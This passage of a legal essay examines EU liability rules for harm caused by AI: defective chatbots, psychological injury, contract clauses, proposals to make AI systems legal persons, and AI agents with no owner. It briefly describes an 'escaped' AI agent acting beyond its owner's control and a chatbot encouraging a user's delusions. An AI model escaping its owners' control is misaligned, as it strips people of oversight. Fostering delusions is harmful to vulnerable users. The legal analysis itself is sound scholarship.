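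A better argument for Herrerías Castro's rule is that operators who had to pay for every false statement might make their chatbots refuse to discuss named people at all, even when the information was true and useful. Strict liability for injuries caused by robots doesn't discourage speech this way. The risk to speech justifies some protection for an operator that has already taken sensible precautions, but not for one that released a chatbot without ordinary safeguards and waited for complaints. National courts could reasonably regard such a release as fault even before any notice arrives.

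### Leaked data and psychological harm

Under the directive, someone whose family photographs are deleted by a defective app can also claim the cost of restoring them if there is no backup, but has no claim for the leak alone if the app exposes them to strangers. EU data protection law provides compensation separately, mainly from the organisations that decide how personal data are used or that process them on another's behalf.

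In the 2026 double issue of the European Review of Private Law, Pieter Wolters, Nynke Brouwer and Tim Walree examine how the directive and the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's cybersecurity law for digital products, affect the duty to secure personal data and liability for failing to do so. The two laws are linked because a product can be defective under the directive if it is easy to break into, and violating a mandatory cybersecurity rule can trigger the presumption of a defect.

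If an intruder exploits a security hole in the delivery robot to steer it into the pedestrian, the maker is liable for the injury despite the intruder's part in it. If the intruder instead uses the same hole to copy the robot's footage of passers-by, the directive does not entitle those people to compensation for the loss of privacy. The delivery company may owe them compensation under data protection law, but the maker may owe them nothing if it never handled the footage, even though it left the hole.

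The directive covers some psychological harm. In an editorial in the same issue, Janssen asks whether AI-induced psychosis is a new legal phenomenon. A diagnosed psychosis should count as personal injury, because the recitals cover medically certified damage to mental health that affects a person's general condition and could require treatment. Ordinary distress does not qualify. Oddly, this means the builder might have an arguable claim for depression brought on by the chatbot's false statement, but none for the ruined reputation that led to the depression.

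It is harder to show that the chatbot was defective. Its maker can point to the rule that information is not a product, which excludes the content of digital files. But according to the recitals, software can also cause damage when it runs, and a chatbot composes its replies by running. A user whose delusions it encouraged for weeks seems to have a better claim than one who merely believed a wrong fact, because the first user's complaint is about how the system behaves. A warning that the chatbot makes mistakes would not necessarily protect the maker, especially if vulnerable people can be expected to use it.

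Causation may be even harder to prove. Psychosis has many causes, and the presumption about typical damage relies mainly on similar cases, which will be scarce for a new phenomenon. The claimant would probably need the presumption for complex cases instead. The recitals' examples of a complex causal link include a useful parallel, the link between a medicine and the start of an illness.

### What a contract can exclude

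Under the directive, a maker can't use a contract to escape liability to an injured person. Businesses can't claim under the directive, so if the robot wrecks itself or ruins a day's deliveries, the delivery company has to rely on its contract with the maker, which may well limit what it can recover.

Claes and Herbosch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Contractual Liability Limitations*, ask when contractual limits on liability for AI should be valid. They start from the observation that AI systems usually perform very well but sometimes make glaring mistakes that no human would make. They conclude that a clause excluding liability for these occasional mistakes is generally permissible if the AI system is itself the subject of the contract, but appears unacceptable if a party uses AI to perform an obligation that the contract defines without mentioning AI.

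On this view, the robot's maker could limit its liability to the delivery company for a rare, absurd error, because the company knowingly bought an AI system. But if the company promised a customer only that a parcel would arrive, and its robot drives the parcel into a canal, the company shouldn't be able to rely on a clause excluding liability for AI errors. The customer had no reason to accept the risks specific to robots.

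That seems fair, but the distinction may be easy to get around. A company could add a line to its standard terms saying that it may use AI, and argue that its customers had accepted the risk. Courts would have to decide whether a sentence that few customers read changes what they were promised.

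## Whether AI systems should be legal persons

Every rule discussed so far makes a human or a company pay for the harm an AI system causes. The law could instead make the system owe the money, but it would first have to treat the system as a legal person. The European Parliament raised this possibility in 2017 and rejected it in 2020. Victor Schollaert then defended it in the European Review of Private Law as an option that lawyers had dismissed too easily.

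### What Parliament asked for

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) asked the Commission to propose a directive on robots and to consider "all possible legal solutions" for liability when assessing the directive's impact. Parliament listed six, the last of which was "creating a specific legal status for robots in the long run". Under this status, "at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots" might become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Parliament added that "electronic personality" might apply wherever robots make autonomous decisions or deal independently with other people.

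Parliament made this request in a resolution, which had no legal force. It also said that, for the time being, a human had to be responsible. Electronic personality was one of six options, and the other five concerned insurance, compensation funds and a register of robots. An annex set out what Parliament wanted the directive to contain. Its recommendations on liability included compulsory insurance and a fund but not electronic personality, so calling the resolution a plan for robot personhood would be an exaggeration.

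The idea of making AI systems legal persons met strong opposition. *Legal Personhood for AI* (Dešić, 2025) recounts that a 2016 study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee called it "neither useful nor appropriate" and preferred insurance combined with a no-fault compensation fund. In April 2018, more than 250 AI experts attacked the idea in an open letter. They argued that a status modelled on human beings would give robots human rights, and that one modelled on companies wouldn't work because a company has people who represent it and make its decisions.

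The Commission did not take up the idea of electronic persons. Novelli, Bongiovanni and Sartor (2021), in *A conceptual framework for legal personality and its application to AI*, point out that the EU has no power to decide who is a legal person under national law. Each country would have had to create its own electronic persons, so a robot might have been a legal person in France but not in Germany.

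By October 2020 the European Parliament had changed its mind. In the resolution that called for strict liability for operators, it considered legal personality for AI unnecessary because nearly all harm from AI results from someone building, deploying or interfering with the system. Its draft regulation assumed that AI systems have neither legal personality nor a human conscience. *Refusing to award legal personality to AI*, a critique first published on the European Law Blog, notes that Parliament also rejected personality that month in a resolution on intellectual property, for fear of discouraging human creators.

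### Schollaert's case for considering it

In *AI and Legal Personality in Private Law*, Schollaert (2023) separates whether the law *can* make an AI system a person from whether it *should*. Many authors think it can't, because AI systems differ too much from humans or lack the necessary capacities. Schollaert replies that legal personality is a purely legal concept, so a legislature can confer it on whatever it likes. An AI person wouldn't need the same rights and duties as a human being or a company, since these already vary from one kind of person to another.

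Existing law supports him here. *Legal Personhood* (Kurki, 2023) explains that infants are legal persons, although other people exercise their rights for them and nobody holds them responsible for what they do. Some countries have made temples and rivers legal persons, with humans to look after their affairs. A robot that became a person only for liability purposes would be almost the reverse of an infant, because it would owe compensation but need few rights beyond the right to own money. Legislatures therefore don't have to model a robot's personhood on a human's, which answers much of the worry about human rights in the open letter.

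The letter's point about companies is harder to answer. *Refusing to award legal personality to AI* replies that humans would run AI persons just as they run companies. But if someone runs the robot, the pedestrian can sue them, so there is less reason to make the robot a person.

Schollaert considers whether the law *should* make AI systems legal persons, and he argues from civil liability. He thinks personality could close a possible accountability gap and help with the burden of proof, and he finds many of the arguments against it less solid than they seem. He concludes that personality may not be a panacea but is worth considering, though his title puts a question mark after "worth considering".

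Legal personality might close the gap, because the pedestrian could sue the robot without finding out whether the maker, the supplier of the vision software or the delivery company was to blame. *Refusing to award legal personality to AI* argues at more length that a victim would face one identifiable opponent close to home instead of a developer, a deployer and a user who may be in three different countries.

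Personhood is less certain to help the pedestrian with proof, because changing the defendant doesn't settle what the pedestrian has to prove. If the robot is liable only for fault, the pedestrian must show that it was careless, and it isn't obvious what carelessness means for a machine. If the robot is liable without fault, the claim becomes much easier to prove, but the legislature could achieve the same by making the delivery company strictly liable.

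Bove (2025), in *De rol van rechtspersoonlijkheid voor de inpassing van AI in het aansprakelijkheidsrecht*, a master's thesis at Hasselt University, tests the idea of legal personality for AI on self-driving vehicles. Bove finds that personality would ease the burden of proof somewhat but create new problems and leave victims no better off overall. The thesis also reports that Schollaert and De Bruyne welcomed the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive, partly because claimants would still have had to prove too much before its presumption could help them. Anyone who shares that criticism has good reason to consider more radical remedies.

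### The expert group's objections

Parliament's 2020 resolution cited *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), a report by the New Technologies Formation of the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies. The experts accepted that an electronic person could have fewer rights than a company, and in theory only duties. They therefore did not dispute the first half of Schollaert's argument, but they saw no use for an electronic person.

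In their view, even when a fully autonomous system causes harm, the risk generally belongs to an existing person or company. Where it doesn't, they preferred making new rules for individuals to creating a new category of legal person. They considered only liability and took no position on whether an AI system might, for example, sit on a company's board.

The experts' main practical objection was that a robot without assets could not pay damages. Someone would have to fund it, and the size of the fund would in effect cap its liability. Victims who were not fully compensated would try to recover the rest from the people behind the robot, as creditors sometimes do with companies. The experts called this "piercing the electronic veil". If the robot were to earn its own money, lawmakers would also have to decide what transactions it could make.

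The experts proposed treating the robot like an employee without making it a person. If a human courier carelessly knocks someone down, the courier's employer usually has to pay. A company that replaces the courier with a robot would be liable on the same terms. Courts would compare the robot with a human courier until robots became better than people. They would then compare it with other robots that the company could reasonably have used.

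This gives courts a way to judge a machine's conduct and gives the pedestrian a defendant that probably has money. It would work better in some countries than others, because the experts tied it to each one's existing rules on employers. German tort law lets an employer escape liability by showing that it chose and supervised the employee carefully, so the pedestrian in Cologne could still lose the case.

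### A robot with 50,000 euros

Suppose a legislature makes the delivery robot a legal person, holds it strictly liable and requires the company to give it 50,000 euros. If the pedestrian's loss is 80,000 euros, the robot pays its 50,000 and the pedestrian is left 30,000 euros short. If the robot injures someone else the next day, that person gets nothing until somebody gives the robot more money.

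The missing 30,000 euros could come from the company, but then the company is liable for the robot after all. The money could also come from an insurer, and somebody would have to pay the premiums. The robot could pay them from its delivery fees, but that money would otherwise have gone to the company.

A cap on what the company can lose also weakens its reasons to be careful. For example, a better sensor might cost 600 euros a year and lower the yearly chance of an 80,000-euro accident by one percentage point. It would prevent 800 euros of expected harm a year, so it would be worth buying. But if the company can lose only the robot's 50,000 euros, the sensor would save the company just 500 euros a year, giving it a financial reason not to buy the sensor. Full insurance would correct this only if the insurer charged less for robots with the sensor.

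A defender of legal personality can reply that company law already allows all this. The delivery company could set up a subsidiary with 50,000 euros and let it run the robots. Lawmakers who accept thinly funded subsidiaries can't easily reject electronic persons for the same weakness, and they could require more capital, compulsory insurance or a guarantee from the owner. This is a good reply to the claim that robot persons must leave victims unpaid, but a weaker argument for creating them, since the pedestrian's compensation would still come from the owner or an insurer.

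Critics also fear that makers would use their robots' legal personality to avoid liability. This danger is limited in the EU, because an injured pedestrian could still sue the maker under the Revised Product Liability Directive. But Western legal systems traditionally distinguish persons from things, so a maker might argue that a robot that had become a legal person was no longer a product. A legislature would have to rule this argument out expressly, or the pedestrian could lose the best claim available.

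### What personality adds to insurance

The expert group argued that a self-driving car's legal personality, for example, would be "a mere formality" if the car had enough assets or insurance to pay victims what they receive under existing rules.

That is nearly right for the delivery robot, though legal personality could have two small advantages. It would give the pedestrian a fixed defendant, even if the robot had changed hands several times. It would also protect the robot's 50,000 euros if the delivery company went bankrupt, because the money would not belong to the company and its other creditors could not take it.

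Insurance can provide both. Parliament's 2017 list included a public register where anyone could look up a robot's number and find out about the fund behind it, and a register of insurers would work the same way. EU law already lets victims of car accidents claim directly from the driver's insurer. With a similar rule for robots, the pedestrian would receive the full 80,000 euros even if the company went bankrupt.

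### Contracts made through AI

In 2017 the European Parliament claimed that traditional contract rules could not apply to machines that choose whom to deal with, negotiate terms and conclude contracts. A less drastic view is that such a machine is only a tool that a person uses to make a contract.

Poncibò (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Communication Tool in Contract Law*, examines AI systems that express a person's consent to a contract. She asks whether the systems' declarations create obligations, and who is liable when a gap in communication leads to a mistake. The candidates for liability include the parties, the programmers, the AI systems and "oracles", which are services that feed outside data into automated contracts.

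Suppose the delivery company's purchasing software should order 50 batteries but orders 500. If the software is a communication tool, the order is the company's own, as if an employee had mistyped a number in an email. The software doesn't need legal personality, and the seller has a customer who can pay. Whether the company can get out of the contract depends on the national law of mistake. German law, for example, lets a party undo a contract because of certain errors, but generally makes that party compensate the other side for losses from relying on it.

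The comparison with a typing error is less convincing if the software ordered 500 batteries because it predicted a shortage. The order then contained no transmission error, but nobody at the company had decided to order 500 batteries. Poncibò concludes that reliance on AI seriously challenges contract theory but also offers a chance to move from consent as a mere formality to new models of consent. One possibility is to look for consent in the company's decision to use the software and in the limits the company set, such as a maximum price.

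Basu and Sahoo (2025), in *Contracting With Artificial Intelligence*, are warier. They reject the assumption that AI in contracting is inherently harmless. They argue that the most contentious step is removing humans from contract formation, which challenges the theories behind contract law, so courts would need a strong reason to enforce the resulting contracts. They want lawyers to consider two lasting features of contract law before deciding how to use AI: the parties' freedom to decide for themselves, and the law's "dynamism", meaning that it has kept redefining its boundaries as society and technology changed.

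The relevant autonomy is that of the parties, and it can support either side. A business should be free to let software bargain for it, but a bargain that no human considered is hard to describe as an exercise of that freedom. Dynamism seems to favour adapting the existing rules, since contract law accommodated telegraphs and vending machines without making them legal persons.

### AI agents without an owner

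An AI system can be a communication tool only if someone is communicating through it. Recent work on AI agents (systems that can pursue goals and make transactions with little supervision) also considers what should happen when no such person can be found. Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, takes two examples from researchers at Google DeepMind: an "escaped" AI system that acts beyond its owner's control, and an "orphan" whose owner has disappeared.

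Some scholars would prevent the problem by requiring every agent to have an identifiable human behind it. Brensing thinks this works for current systems but not for future ones that no human really controls. He also cites Hadfield and Koh, who suggested in 2025 that agents could be legal persons if they held assets that a court could seize. The expert group set much the same condition in 2019.

Brensing's own proposal relies on company law. An AI system would act through an operating company with a limited purpose, and a holding company under human control would own the operating company and bear ultimate liability. A pilot with limited companies in the EU is under development. Like Schollaert, Brensing regards legal personality as a tool and thinks lawmakers can choose what it includes. He takes no position on whether AI systems are conscious. Baeyaert, in *Beyond Personhood*, also supports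 limited recognition in fields such as finance and medical diagnosis, with humans still ultimately accountable.

Under Brensing's scheme, the operating company would pay the pedestrian its 50,000 euros and the holding company would pay the other 30,000. The pedestrian would be fully compensated, but only because a company under human control is liable, and a legislature can make that company liable without the extra layer. The scheme also depends on someone setting up the holding company. LoPucki, whom Brensing discusses, warned in 2017 that companies run by algorithms would help people evade responsibility. People with that aim are unlikely to set up a company that would be ultimately liable.

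The case for legal personality is stronger when an agent's owner has vanished but the agent has money. If the agent has earned 200,000 euros, for example, a victim may have no one to sue even though there is enough money to pay. Making the agent a legal person would give the victim a defendant, but a narrower rule might be enough. English maritime law lets some claimants sue a ship itself and have the court sell it to pay them, and lawmakers could allow a similar claim against an agent's account. Neither solution helps if the account is empty. The victim then needs a compensation fund like those that already pay people injured by uninsured drivers.
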